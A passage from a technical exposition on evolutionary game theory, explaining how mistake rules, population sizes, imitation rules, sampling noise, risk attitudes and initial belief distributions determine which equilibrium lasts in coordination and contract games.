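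The switch happens when the multiplier reaches 4/3, where the row player's loss from deviating at B is 0.4. Below that point, the row player loses little by deviating from B, so it deviates often and B is fragile. A larger multiplier makes these deviations rarer, which protects B even though the row player prefers A. A remains risk-dominant throughout, because multiplying one player's payoffs multiplies both products of deviation losses by the same number.

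Staudigl found two conditions under which stakes cannot cause such a reversal, provided that mistakes that lose more payoff are always rarer. If both thresholds are below one half, A lasts whatever the stakes. If the two players' payoffs have the same scale, meaning that the losses at A and B add up to the same total for both players, the risk-dominant equilibrium lasts. In the original table, both totals are 1.

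If mistakes are uniform, meaning equally likely however much they lower a player's payoff, neither equilibrium is favored for this pair. One mistake is enough to leave either A or B, whatever the payoffs, so the two players spend half their time at each equilibrium, even when mistakes become rarer.

Counting mistakes becomes informative again with more than two players, but when players have separate roles, more than one equilibrium can still last. Maruta and Okada (2009) studied such games using Young's sampling model in *Stochastically Stable Equilibria in Coordination Games with Multiple Populations*. Suppose that four firms choose between two technical standards, and a standard pays only if all four adopt it. All four use B until one firm mistakenly uses A in every round that the others sample. The other three now expect neither standard to pay, so they are indifferent and may all switch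 to A. The first firm then does best by staying with A. The same number of mistakes can take them from A to B.

Both standards are therefore stochastically stable even if one pays somewhat more. For four firms, this holds as long as neither pays more than twice as much as the other. If the firms instead came from a single population and met in random groups of four, only the better-paying standard would be stochastically stable. Maruta and Okada explain that a single-population model cannot represent one particular role having switched while the others have not.

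### When each role has a large population

With many agents in each role, even uniform mistakes can determine which equilibrium lasts. In the A-and-B game with 100 agents in each role, the population leaves B if 30 column agents make mistakes, because row agents then do better with A, or if 60 row agents make mistakes, because column agents then do better with A. It leaves A if 40 row agents or 70 column agents make mistakes. Leaving B therefore takes at least 30 mistakes and leaving A takes at least 40, so A lasts.

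If there are 150 column agents and still 100 row agents, it takes 45 column mistakes to persuade the row agents to leave B. Leaving A still takes 40 row mistakes, so B lasts. The lasting equilibrium changes from A to B when column agents outnumber row agents by 4 to 3. As the number of column agents grows, a given share of them becomes less likely to err together, so the mistakes that matter are those of the row agents. The column agents respond to those mistakes, and they move more easily towards B because they prefer it.

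The larger population would lose this advantage if agents made mistakes only towards their own favourite. It would then take 60 mistakes by row agents to leave B and 105 mistakes by column agents to leave A, so A, the smaller population's favourite, would last.

Under logit choice, neither population size nor stakes affect which equilibrium lasts in large populations. The difficulty of leaving an equilibrium now depends on the total loss, which is the number of mistakes multiplied by the loss from each. With 100 agents on each side, leaving B takes 60 row mistakes at a loss of 0.3 each or 30 column mistakes at 0.6 each, for a total of 18 either way. Leaving A takes 40 row mistakes at 0.7 or 70 column mistakes at 0.4, for a total of 28 either way. Tripling the row payoffs triples the loss from row mistakes at both equilibria, so the column agents' route has the smaller total each time, and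 those totals are still 18 and 28. Making one population larger has a similar effect. Staudigl proved that the risk-dominant equilibrium always lasts in this case. With one player per role, leaving either equilibrium always takes one mistake, so needing fewer mistakes cannot offset a larger loss from each.

This result is specific to logit choice. Another common model, probit choice, adds normally distributed noise to payoffs. The resistance to a mistake, a measure of how unlikely it is, is then half the square of the payoff loss, so large mistakes are much rarer than small ones. With equal payoff scales, probit also selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. But if the column threshold is 0.65 instead of 0.6 and the row payoffs are tripled, the resistance to leaving B is 0.058 per agent in each population, compared with 0.042 for leaving A. B therefore lasts under probit, although A is risk-dominant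 and lasts under logit.

When mistakes are rare, logit and probit agents almost always play the same best replies, so their usual behaviour doesn't show which rule they follow. But the equilibrium that lasts depends on how often different rare mistakes occur relative to one another. Staudigl accepts that earlier research ended hopes of a robust theory of selection based on stochastic stability, and instead works out the prediction for each mistake rule.

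### More than two equilibria

With three or more equilibria, comparing the fewest mistakes needed to leave each one does not always show which will last, because the population may reach one equilibrium by passing through another. Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, illustrates the full calculation with norms about property in marriage. Men and women each propose that the husband should own the property, that the wife should, or that they should own it jointly. If they agree on a sole owner, the owner gets 5 and the other gets 1. If they agree on joint ownership, each gets 3, and if they disagree, both get nothing.

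Suppose the norm is for husbands to own everything, which gives women a payoff of 1. If a share $p$ of men mistakenly propose that wives own everything, which gives women 5, women do better by agreeing when $5p > 1-p$, or $p > 1/6$. Joint ownership gives women only 3, so moving to it takes more mistakes. Women do better by agreeing to it when $3p > 1-p$, or $p > 1/4$. Moving from joint ownership to either kind of sole ownership requires mistakes by 3/8 of one sex.

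Each norm is tested by choosing one move out of every other norm, so that every chain of moves ends at the norm being tested, and adding up the resistances of those moves. The norm with the lowest possible total is stochastically stable. For joint ownership, the lowest total is $1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12$, reached by moving from one kind of sole ownership to the other and then to joint ownership. For either kind of sole ownership, it is $3/8 + 1/6 = 13/24$, so joint ownership lasts.

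According to Young, a norm with an extreme division is easy to dislodge because a few unusual proposals are enough to tempt the dissatisfied side. Young proved that the process selects efficient norms and comes close to maximizing the satisfaction of the least satisfied side, where satisfaction is a side's payoff as a fraction of the most it could get under any norm.

### Four divisions from four kinds of mistakes

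*Conventional Contracts* (Young, 1998) uses the same process to model how customary contracts form. In a contract game, one agent from each of two populations proposes a contract. If the proposals match, both agents get what the contract gives them, and otherwise both get nothing. The A-and-B game was a contract game with two contracts. With many possible contracts, the question is how the two sides will divide what they can gain.

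Hwang, Lim and colleagues, in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, showed that which equilibrium lasts depends on how likely different mistakes are and whether they are intentional. Mistakes may all be equally likely or, as under logit choice, rarer when they lose the agent more payoff. They are intentional if an agent who departs from its best reply always asks for more and never for less. The four combinations lead to four different divisions when the populations are large and of equal size and the available contracts are close together.

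To see how far apart the divisions can be, suppose that tenants and landlords choose among contracts that give the tenant $t$ and the landlord

$$f = 20 - \frac{t^2}{5}.$$

A tenant can get at most 10 and a landlord at most 20. The table gives the lowest cost of escaping a contract, per agent in each population. In every row, the contract with the highest escape cost is the one that lasts. In the second row, $f^+$ is the landlord's payoff under the next contract in the tenants' favour, and $t^-$ is the tenant's payoff under the next contract in the landlords' favour.

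| Mistakes | Cost of the cheapest escape: the smaller of | Division that lasts | Tenant gets | Landlord gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, unintentional | $\frac{f}{f+20}$ and $\frac{t}{t+10}$ | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6.18 | 12.36 |
| Uniform, intentional | $\frac{f}{f+f^+}$ and $\frac{t}{t+t^-}$ | Nash | 5.77 | 13.33 |
| Logit, unintentional | $\frac{tf}{f+20}$ and $\frac{tf}{t+10}$ | Logit | 6.62 | 11.23 |
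| Logit, intentional | $\frac{t}{2}$ and $\frac{f}{2}$ | Egalitarian | 7.81 | 7.81 |

With uniform, unintentional mistakes, it takes the fewest mistakes to dislodge a contract when agents on one side offer the other side its maximum. Landlords who get $f$ will switch once a share $f/(f+20)$ of tenants propose the contract that gives landlords 20. Tenants who get $t$ will switch once a share $t/(t+10)$ of landlords propose the one that gives tenants 10. A contract that leaves either side far below its maximum is therefore easy to dislodge, and the most durable one, the Kalai-Smorodinsky division, gives both sides the same fraction of their maximum. In the example that fraction is 61.8%, and dislodging the contract takes mistakes by 38% of one side.

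If mistakes are intentional, agents experiment only with asking for more. This avoids the strange case in which the side that is doing well brings about change by mistakenly giving everything away. Asking for slightly more is the most effective, because the other side then has the least to give up. The landlords' best reply changes when slightly more than half of the tenants ask for the next contract in the tenants' favour, and the exact share depends on the proportion of their payoff that landlords would give up. The most durable contract is the one at which a small step in either direction would take the same proportion of the losing side's payoff. This contract maximises the product $tf$, so it is the Nash division. Hwang and colleagues credit this result to Naidu, Hwang and Bowles.

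The selection of the Nash division depends on very small differences in the number of mistakes needed to dislodge each contract. If contracts are spaced 0.1 apart in the tenant's payoff, the contract that gives tenants 5.8 is near the Nash division and the one that gives them 6.2 is near the Kalai-Smorodinsky division. With 1,000 agents on each side, dislodging either contract takes 505 mistakes. The theorem holds because it lets the population grow as large as necessary for each spacing, but a real population might be too small for these differences to select the Nash division.

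Under logit choice, how hard a contract is to dislodge depends on the number of mistakes needed multiplied by the loss from each. An agent who departs from the customary contract fails to reach agreement and loses its whole payoff, which is $t$ for a tenant and $f$ for a landlord. When mistakes are intentional, about half the population on either side must err to change the other side's best reply, so the difficulty depends mainly on the size of the loss. The poorer side has less to lose and errs more often, so the contract that is hardest to dislodge gives the poorer side as much as possible. In the example, this contract gives both sides 7.81, although no agent in the model cares about equality or knows the other side's payoffs.

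Unintentional logit mistakes combine an extreme offer with the loss from making it. Both costs in the table have the product $tf$ in the numerator, as in the Nash division, but their denominators contain the two maximum payoffs. Hwang and colleagues had not found the resulting division in the earlier literature and named it the logit bargaining solution.

The logit solution can give a group less when every contract becomes worth more to that group. Suppose tenants and landlords divide 10 points, and each gets 5 under all four rules. If every contract then becomes worth 10% more to tenants, their payoff falls to 4.71 under the logit solution but rises under the other three. Tenants' maximum possible payoff is now higher, which makes an extreme offer from landlords more tempting to them, so fewer landlord mistakes are needed to displace the contracts that favour tenants.

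The four divisions also respond differently to stakes. If all the landlords' payoffs double, the Kalai-Smorodinsky and Nash contracts stay the same, because uniform mistakes don't depend on the size of a loss. The egalitarian contract changes to one that gives tenants and landlords 8.83 each. Before the doubling, that contract would have given landlords only 4.41. As in the two-player game, agents with more at stake make fewer mistakes and end up with a contract they like less.

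Banning contracts that nobody uses can also change which contract lasts. Suppose a law bans every contract that gives landlords more than 15. Under uniform, unintentional mistakes, the lasting contract without this law gives landlords 12.36, which the law would still allow. But the law lowers the most that tenants can mistakenly offer from 20 to 15, so contracts that are worse for landlords become harder to dislodge. The lasting contract then gives landlords 10.40 and tenants 6.93. The law would not change the Nash and egalitarian contracts, because intentional mistakes lead only to neighbouring contracts.

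All these results assume that both sides make mistakes by the same rule and that any mismatch leaves both with nothing. In a demand game, agents who ask for too little still get what they asked for, so lowering a demand is less risky. Hwang and colleagues report that in this game three of the four kinds of mistakes lead to the Nash division, while intentional logit mistakes lead to a more equal one. For contract games, they consider the egalitarian division the most likely long-run norm, because most mistakes in their experiments were demands for more and mistakes with larger payoff losses were rarer.

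## What if agents differ in how they choose, err or treat risk?

In most of the models so far, agents may differ in their payoffs, roles and speeds, but they follow the same decision rule. A real population may mix people who calculate with people who copy, and people who know the facts with people who have heard only a few anecdotes. Such a mixture can end up somewhere that none of these groups would have reached alone.

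### Two imitation rules that lead to a third outcome

Golman (2010), in *Why Learning Doesn’t Add Up*, combined two ways of copying. Under both, an agent looks at a randomly chosen member of the population and decides whether to adopt that member's action. An agent who imitates the best does so only if the action currently has the highest payoff of all. An agent who uses the replicator rule adopts action $j$ with probability

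$$\frac{u_j-u_{\min}}{u_{\max}-u_{\min}},$$

where $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest current payoffs. Used alone, this second rule produces the same paths as replicator dynamics. If agents use it with probability $p$ and otherwise imitate the best, the shares change according to

$$\dot x_i = x_i\left[\,p\,\frac{u_i-\bar u}{u_{\max}-u_{\min}} + (1-p)\,(b_i-\bar b)\right],$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if action $i$ is the best reply and 0 otherwise, and $\bar b$ is the share already using the best reply.

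Golman's game has five actions and payoffs that depend on a large number $N$. The table gives the row agent's payoffs. Golman numbers the actions, and the names describe what they do.

| | Exploit | Gamble | Team | Solo | Blunder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exploit** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $N$ |
| **Gamble** | $\ln N$ | $\ln N$ | $\ln N - N$ | $\ln N - N$ | $\ln N$ |
| **Team** | 0 | 0 | 1 | $1-\frac1N$ | 0 |
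| **Solo** | $1-\frac1N$ | $1-\frac1N$ | $1-\frac1N$ | $1-\frac1N+\frac1{N^2}$ | $1-\frac1N$ |
| **Blunder** | $-N^2$ | $-N^2$ | $-N^2$ | $-N^2$ | $-N^2$ |

Gamble, Team and Solo are strict equilibria. Blunder is always the worst choice, and Exploit is worthwhile only while others choose Blunder. Golman proved that as $N$ grows, almost every starting point leads to Gamble if agents only imitate the best, to Team if they only use the replicator rule, and to Solo if they use any fixed mixture of the two.

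To see why, suppose each action starts with a fifth of the population. Exploit is the best reply at first, so agents who imitate the best copy only Exploit, and the other four actions decline at the same rate. Under the replicator rule, Blunder's payoff is so low that the other four actions look almost equally good, and only Blunder declines. With a mixture of the rules and a large $N$, the shares of Gamble, Team and Solo relative to Exploit shrink in proportion to $e^{-(1-p)t}$, while Blunder's shrinks in proportion to $e^{-t}$. When Blunder is down to a share of about $1/N$, Exploit's payoff has fallen to about 1, and Team and Solo each have a share of about $N^p/N$. Gamble's payoff is then roughly

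$$\ln N - 2N^p.$$

Let $N$ be 10,000. If everyone imitates the best, $p$ is 0 and Gamble's payoff is about 7.2, more than any other action's, so Gamble spreads to the whole population. If agents use each rule half the time, about 1% of the population is still at Team and another 1% at Solo, which lowers Gamble's payoff to about −190. Solo is now the best reply, with a payoff close to 1, and agents who imitate the best spread it. If everyone uses the replicator rule, Team and Solo both keep large shares. Solo does better than Team while some agents still use Exploit, but once Exploit has almost vanished, Team has a tiny advantage and slowly takes over.

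Even a very small share of a second rule can change the outcome, but the share needed depends on which rule is added. Adding a 1% chance of imitating the best to a population of replicator learners is enough at $N = 10{,}000$. The replicator rule divides payoff differences by about $N^2$, so the gap between Solo and Team changes the probability of copying by at most about one in a hundred million, and the occasional imitation of the best outweighs it. When the replicator rule is instead added to imitation of the best, the approximation above implies that it needs a weight of about 15% at $N = 10{,}000$ to stop Gamble. A weight of 10% suffices only when $N$ exceeds about 55 billion, and a weight of 1% only when $N$ is around $10^{245}$. The theorem allows an arbitrarily small weight, but when the replicator rule is the one added, the game has to become more extreme as the weight shrinks.

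The theorem assumes that every agent sometimes uses each rule. Golman also wrote equations for two fixed groups, each using one rule, and reports that this version behaves like the first in at least some games. Nothing similar to the theorem's result can happen in a single population with two actions, because both rules, and any mixture of them, then have the same tipping point.

### Mixtures that keep the classic result

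Newton (2021) showed in *Conventions under Heterogeneous Behavioural Rules* that agents can follow many different rules without changing which equilibrium lasts when mistakes are rare. The rules must all have a property called asymmetry towards the same action.

The definition uses resistance, the previous section's measure of how unlikely a switch is. A switch that an agent would make even without mistakes has zero resistance. The definition compares two population states, where everyone who uses action B in the first uses action A in the second. An agent's rule is asymmetric towards A if switching from A to B in the first state has at least as much resistance as switching from B to A in the second. In a population where anyone can meet anyone, this means that joining A is never harder than joining B at the same level of support.

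The stag hunt has this property towards hare. If a share $q$ of the population hunts stag, a hare hunter who switches to stag loses $4-6q$. If the same share hunts hare, a stag hunter who switches to hare loses $2-6q$, which is always two points less than the first loss. A losing switch has a resistance equal to the loss under logit choice and equal to 1 under uniform mistakes, so both rules are asymmetric towards hare.

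A mixture of two asymmetric rules is also asymmetric. The chance that an agent makes a given switch is a weighted average of its chances under the two rules. As mistakes become rarer, the larger chance dominates the average, so the chance under the mixture falls at the slower of the two rates. If joining A is no harder than joining B under either rule, it is no harder under the mixture. Newton proved that asymmetry survives whether one agent alternates between rules or different agents follow different rules, and whether agents revise at the same time or separately. Marcin Pęski had already proved that if the whole process is asymmetric towards A, then the state where everyone uses A is stochastically stable, whatever network connects the agents. A population in which some hunters follow logit choice and the rest make uniform mistakes therefore still ends up at hare in the long run.

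Newton's working paper, *Conventions under Heterogeneous Choice Rules*, shows that when an agent compares their own payoffs, their choice rule is asymmetric towards A if A is the better choice for them at even odds. Agents may have different payoffs as long as this holds for each of them. The condition did not hold in the two-player game used to illustrate Staudigl's analysis, where even odds favoured a different action for each player.

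An agent may also care about its partner. Suppose each hunter gives weight $\alpha$ to the partner's payoff and $1-\alpha$ to its own. Hunting stag alone is then worth $1+7\alpha$, and hunting hare while the partner hunts stag is worth $8-7\alpha$. At even odds, stag is at least as good when

$$10 + (1+7\alpha) \ge (8-7\alpha) + 5,$$

or $\alpha \ge 1/7$. If every hunter's weight is above one seventh, but not so high that hare stops being an equilibrium, stag becomes the action that lasts. The hunters need not have the same weight or make mistakes in the same way.

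Newton's sufficient conditions are stricter when agents imitate the best. Agents must get at least as much when everyone uses A as when everyone uses B, and in a mismatch the agent using A must get at least as much as the one using B. Stag fails the second condition, because a lone stag hunter gets 1 while the partner gets 8, and hare fails the first, so the theorem makes no prediction for a stag hunt that includes such imitators. Newton notes that earlier studies found the payoff-dominant equilibrium to be stochastically stable under imitation without the second condition, but only by assuming particular patterns of interaction and comparison.

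Golman's result is consistent with Newton's theorem because Golman's two rules favour different actions. Golman points out that an equilibrium whose basin covers almost every starting point is also the one that lasts when mistakes are rare. With rare mistakes, imitating the best would therefore select Gamble and the replicator rule would select Team. If both rules were asymmetric towards the same action, that action would be stochastically stable under each, but this game has no such action.

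### When some agents rely on anecdotes

Agents who follow the same rule can still differ in how much they know. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2025), in *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination*, studied a population in which newcomers steadily replace existing agents. Each newcomer observes the actions of $k$ randomly chosen agents, plays the best reply to that sample, and keeps to it. If $h$ is the share hunting hare and $w(h)$ is the probability that a newcomer chooses hare, then

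$$\dot h = w(h) - h.$$

The equation has the same form as the one for hunters with different thresholds, but now all hunters have the same payoffs and differ in what they happen to see.

Arigapudi and colleagues proved that a two-action coordination game has no stable mixed state if all agents have the same sample size and it is larger than one. The game then has at most one resting point between the two pure outcomes, and that point is unstable. A mixed state can be stable if some agents have small samples and others have very large ones.

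Suppose a share $\alpha$ of newcomers to the stag hunt see two hunters each, and the rest know the true shares. Hare is the better choice when more than a third of the population hunts hare. A newcomer who sees even one hare hunter out of two estimates the share at one half or more and chooses hare, which happens with probability $1-(1-h)^2 = h(2-h)$. The informed newcomers choose stag as long as $h$ is below 1/3. In that range,

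$$\dot h = \alpha h(2-h) - h,$$

which is zero at $h = 2 - 1/\alpha$. This resting point lies between 0 and 1/3 when $\alpha$ is between 1/2 and 3/5. The slope of $w$ there is $2-2\alpha$, which is less than 1, so small deviations die away.

| Share of newcomers who see only two hunters | Stable states |
|---|---|
| Up to 50% | all stag; all hare |
| Between 50% and 60% | a mix with less than a third hunting hare; all hare |
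| 60% or more | all hare |

At $\alpha = 0.55$, about 18% of the population hunts hare at the stable mix, and about 30% of pairs mismatch. Stag has the higher expected payoff there, 8.4 against 7.5 for hare. But a third of the newcomers with small samples see a hare hunter and choose hare, which replaces the hare hunters who leave. The informed newcomers keep hare from spreading further, because stag remains the better choice after small changes in the mix and they continue to choose it.

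This mix is not a Nash equilibrium, since some agents could do better by switching. It persists only if there are always some poorly informed agents. Arigapudi and colleagues expect this because new people keep entering markets such as housing, and because people tend to trust small samples too much.

The general theorem for a single population covers any two-action coordination game in which one action is better when others are equally likely to choose either. Let $\tau$ be the share of others who must use that action before it becomes the better choice. If the largest original sample has more than one observation but fewer than $1/\tau$, giving some suitable share of the agents much larger samples creates a stable mixed state. In the stag hunt, $\tau$ is 1/3 for hare, so the original samples can contain at most two observations.

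When two roles prefer different outcomes, agents can fail to coordinate more often than they succeed. In one example, each side values its favourite outcome 20 times as much as the other outcome. Half the agents on each side see three opponents and half see 1,000. At the stable mix, 77% of each side insist on their favourite and 65% of pairs fail to coordinate. Both ways of coordinating are also stable, so whether agents reach the mix depends on where they start.

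Mismatches can even arise from almost every starting point, but the condition is demanding. Suppose the two sides have the same distribution of sample sizes, and each values its favourite $u$ times as much as the alternative. Let $\theta(k)$ be the share of agents with sample size $k$. Neither pure outcome is stable if

$$\theta(1)\sum_{k<u+1} k\,\theta(k) > 1.$$

If $u = 5$, and half the agents see one opponent and half see five, the left side is $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$, and the populations approach a mix in which 63% of each population insist. In the battle of the sexes with payoffs of 10 and 5, $u$ is 2 and only samples of one or two count. The left side is then at most $\theta(1)\,[2-\theta(1)]$, which never exceeds 1, so no such mix of sample sizes can destabilize both equilibria.

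Unequal noise under logit choice can have a similar effect, though the evidence here is a numerical example rather than a theorem. In the example, agents earn 2.5 for matching on one action, 1 for matching on the other and nothing for a mismatch. If all agents have the same exploration rate, it must reach about 1 to sustain a mixed state in which each action has at least a 10% share. At that rate, an agent chooses the wrong action 27% of the time even when almost everyone else chooses the less valuable one. If 55% of agents instead have a rate of 0.55 and the rest have a rate of 0.01, a mix with 21% using the more valuable action is stable, and the corresponding error rate averaged over all agents is 8%.

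Arigapudi and colleagues suggest that their model may apply to bargaining over houses and used cars, where professionals deal with people who have little experience. They cite Larsen's finding that bargaining failed in about 35% of wholesale used-car auctions in which the highest bid was below the seller's reserve price. A failure rate alone cannot confirm the model, because it doesn't show how much each trader knew.

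### Attitudes to risk

Agents with the same information may still disagree about whether a gamble is worth taking. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replaced the expected payoff in the best-reply calculation with the entropic risk measure. For an uncertain payoff $R$, it is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big],$$

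which for small $\beta$ is approximately the mean plus $\beta/2$ times the variance. Agents with a positive $\beta$ are risk-seeking and give more weight to high payoffs. Agents with a negative $\beta$ are risk-averse and give more weight to low ones. At $\beta = 0$ the measure is the ordinary expected payoff.

If stag pays $a$ against a stag hunter and $b$ against a hare hunter, and hare pays $c$ and $d$, the threshold for hunting stag becomes

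$$\tau_\beta = \frac{e^{\beta d}-e^{\beta b}}{(e^{\beta a}-e^{\beta c})+(e^{\beta d}-e^{\beta b})}.$$

The next table applies this to the stag hunt. Its middle column gives the value an agent puts on an even chance of 10 or 1, which is the payoff from hunting stag when half the population does.

| $\beta$ | Value of an even chance of 10 or 1 | Share that must hunt stag |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.7 | 87% |
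| −0.1 | 4.5 | 79% |
| 0 | 5.5 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 6.5 | 52% |
| 0.2 | 7.3 | 38% |

Under uniform mistakes, stag is stochastically stable in a large population when the threshold is below one half. Setting $\tau_\beta = 1/2$ gives

$$e^{7\beta} = e^{2\beta}+1,$$

and the solution is $\beta \approx 0.117$. At this value, an agent facing even odds values both stag and hare at about 6.63, although hare's expected payoff is a full point higher. The lower threshold also enlarges stag's basin of attraction.

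Under logit choice, the equilibrium that lasts depends on stag's advantage in these adjusted payoffs, averaged over all population states. This puts the cutoff at a $\beta$ of about 0.174. If $\beta$ is between 0.117 and 0.174, stag lasts when mistakes are uniform and hare lasts when they follow the logit rule. Mohammadi and colleagues proved that each rule has a single cutoff whenever one equilibrium is payoff-dominant and the other uses the action with the better worst case. More risk-seeking favours the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and more risk aversion favours the other. Close to the cutoff, the result may hold only in very large populations.

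For symmetric games with more than two actions, sufficient conditions for an equilibrium to last are known under uniform mistakes. For example, it lasts if its payoff is higher, by some margin $\delta$, than anything the other actions can earn, and $\beta$ is above $(\ln 2)/\delta$. In the stag hunt the margin is 2, so the condition requires $\beta$ to exceed 0.347, about three times the exact cutoff.

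Risk attitudes do not matter when the same equilibrium is both more rewarding and safer. Earlier work by Sawa and Wu calls an equilibrium super-dominant if $a \ge d$ and $b \ge c$ for each player, with at least one inequality strict. If stag hunters got 4 together and 1 alone, while hare hunters got 2 together and 0 against a stag hunter, "all stag" would be super-dominant. In large populations, such an equilibrium lasts for every value of $\beta$ under both mistake rules. The two inequalities are also Newton's conditions for imitating the best, and together they make the action the better choice when an opponent is equally likely to play either action. Mixing best repliers with imitators of the best therefore does not change which equilibrium lasts in such a game.

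The result for super-dominant equilibria also holds for two large populations with different risk attitudes, under either mistake rule. For other two-role games, Mohammadi and colleagues derived the number of uniform mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium but did not solve the general logit case.

In the battle of the sexes, their formula implies that the more risk-seeking population gets its favourite outcome. Let $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ be the risk parameters of the row and column populations, and let both populations have the same size. To move everyone from ballet to football, a share $1/(e^{5\beta_1}+2)$ of column agents must err, because row agents then prefer football. To move everyone back, a share $1/(e^{5\beta_2}+2)$ of row agents must err. Football, the row population's favourite, is therefore harder to leave than ballet when $\beta_1$ is larger than $\beta_2$. With 100 agents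 on each side, $\beta_1 = 0.1$ and $\beta_2 = 0$, it takes 34 mistakes to leave football and 28 to leave ballet.

Mohammadi and colleagues simulated a similar conflict between two populations of 100, with half of each population starting on each action. As one population became more risk-seeking, more runs ended at the equilibrium it preferred. This shift happened close to the point where the two equilibria were equally hard to leave, and that point depended on the other population's risk attitude. Khan obtained a related result for players with different behavioural rules. If a player follows a rule of extreme optimism, its preferred convention is always stochastically stable, and under a mild extra condition it is the only convention that is.

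Mohammadi and colleagues leave open what happens when risk attitudes differ within a population or change over time, and whether other measures of risk give the same pattern. Newton's theorem covers some populations with differing risk attitudes. Under uniform mistakes, an agent with a positive $\beta$ makes the same choices as one who maximises the expected value of $e^{\beta u}$, so the theorem applies to such agents. If every hunter's $\beta$ is above 0.117, stag lasts however much $\beta$ varies among them.

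The theorem doesn't cover populations with some hunters above the cutoff and others below, but we can still find which equilibrium lasts by counting the mistakes needed to leave each one. Suppose half the hunters are risk-neutral and the other half share a positive $\beta$. To leave "all hare", a share $\tau_\beta$ of the population must err, after which the risk-seekers switch to stag and the others follow. To leave "all stag", a third of the population must err, after which the risk-neutral hunters switch to hare and the risk-seekers eventually follow. Stag therefore lasts only if $\tau_\beta$ is below 1/3, which requires a $\beta$ of more than about 0.236. At $\beta = 0.2$, hare still lasts, even though a population of only these risk-seekers would end up hunting stag.

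## Do different starting beliefs change the outcome?

Agents with the same payoffs, decision rule and information can still start with different beliefs or habits. These differences may fade with experience, but two populations with the same average belief can reach different equilibria, as we saw with the hunters with mixed beliefs in the first section.

A model therefore has to record how many agents hold each belief or follow each policy (an agent's probabilities of choosing each action).

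### An equation for the whole distribution

Let $x$ be an agent's probability of hunting stag, $p(x,t)$ the density of agents with that probability at time $t$, and $v(x,t)$ the speed at which learning changes it. The share of agents between two values $a$ and $b$ changes only when agents cross one of the ends:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\int_a^b p\,dx = p(a,t)\,v(a,t) - p(b,t)\,v(b,t) = -\int_a^b \frac{\partial (pv)}{\partial x}\,dx.$$

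This holds for every interval, so

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t} = -\frac{\partial (pv)}{\partial x}.$$

Physicists call this the continuity equation and use it for fluids, whose mass moves but is neither created nor destroyed. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (Hu, Leung and colleagues, 2020) derives it for a wide class of learning rules. The derivation assumes that all agents use the same rule with the same learning and exploration rates, and that agents in the same state get the same reward. It also assumes infinitely many agents, but the equation matched simulations with 1,000.

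The equation follows each agent's expected path and leaves out randomness. *Adaptive Learning in Large Populations* (2019) describes it as a first-order approximation and notes that randomness generally keeps a group from settling on exactly one strategy. So when the equation predicts that all agents will converge to one policy, real learners should end up close to that policy.

### When differences never disappear

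Cross learning is an early and simple form of reinforcement learning. After receiving a reward $r$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent moves the probability of the action it chose a fraction $r$ of the way towards 1 and shrinks its other probabilities in proportion. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) restates Börgers and Sarin's result that a single learner using this rule with small steps follows the replicator equation.

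In a population of Cross learners, each agent's speed is $v = x(1-x)(u_S-u_H)$, where $u_S$ and $u_H$ are the current payoffs from stag and hare. Let $m$ be the average of $x$ and $V$ its variance. The average of $x(1-x)$ is $m(1-m)-V$, so

$$\dot m = (u_S-u_H)\,\big[m(1-m)-V\big].$$

With no variance, this is the ordinary replicator equation. Variance slows the change in the average but cannot reverse its direction, as Hu, Leung and colleagues also found. If every hunter hunts stag 70% of the time, the average rises at a rate of 0.042, as in the first section. If half of them hunt stag 50% of the time and the other half 90%, the rate is 0.034. If 70% always hunt stag and 30% never do, the rate is zero, although stag has the higher payoff. A Cross learner never tries an action whose probability has reached zero, so a population of agents who each take only one action never changes.

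Differences between Cross learners are also unusually persistent. Every agent's log-odds, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, change at the same rate, $u_S-u_H$, so the gap between any two agents' log-odds stays constant. In the stag hunt this gap hardly matters in the end, because the log-odds all go to plus infinity or all go to minus infinity, and everyone behaves alike. At a mixed equilibrium, the gap keeps agents playing differently. Suppose that half of a single hawk-dove population starts by playing hawk 60% of the time and the other half 90%. The population's average falls to the equilibrium value of one half, but one group then plays hawk 29% of the time and the other 71%, and neither has any reason to change.

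*Reinforcement learning in population games* (Lahkar and Seymour, 2013) gives an example of a two-action game in which the agents' average policy converges to a mixed equilibrium while their individual policies remain different. The replicator equation is the special case of the paper's model in which all agents start with the same policy.

### How variance can change the winner

In a single population with two actions, the direction of learning depends only on which side of the tipping point the average lies. With two roles, variance can change the equilibrium because it slows one population's learning relative to the other's. In the earlier battle of the sexes example, 40% of row agents and 50% of column agents started out choosing football, and both populations ended at ballet when they learned at equal speeds. Suppose instead that all agents are Cross learners and that every row agent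 starts out choosing football 40% of the time, while half the column agents choose it 5% of the time and half 95%. The column average is still 50%, but it changes so slowly that the row population reaches its tipping point first, and both populations end at football.

With three actions, one population is enough. Lahkar and Seymour found that in three-action coordination games, the equilibrium that Cross learners reach depends on the variance of their initial policies. The equation for the average shows why. Let $m_i$ be the average probability of action $i$, $\bar u = \sum_j m_j u_j$, and $C_{ij}$ the covariance across agents between the probabilities of actions $i$ and $j$. Then

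$$\dot m_i = m_i(u_i-\bar u) - \sum_j C_{ij}\,u_j.$$

With two actions, the covariance term always points directly against the replicator term. With three, it can point in another direction.

Take a game in which two agents get 1 if they choose the same action and nothing otherwise, and a population with two groups.

| | Share of population | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
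| First group | 60% | 57% | 41% | 2% |
| Second group | 40% | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| Average | | 35% | 25% | 40% |

If every agent started with the average policy, C would win because it has the largest share, but in the divided population A wins. B is the weakest action in both cases, and the outcome depends on which action gains the share it loses. When all agents are identical, C initially gains 93% of that share. In the divided population, A gains 87% because nearly all use of B comes from agents who otherwise choose A. Once the first group has settled on A, A has a majority, and the second group slowly follows.

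### Beliefs that converge but still decide

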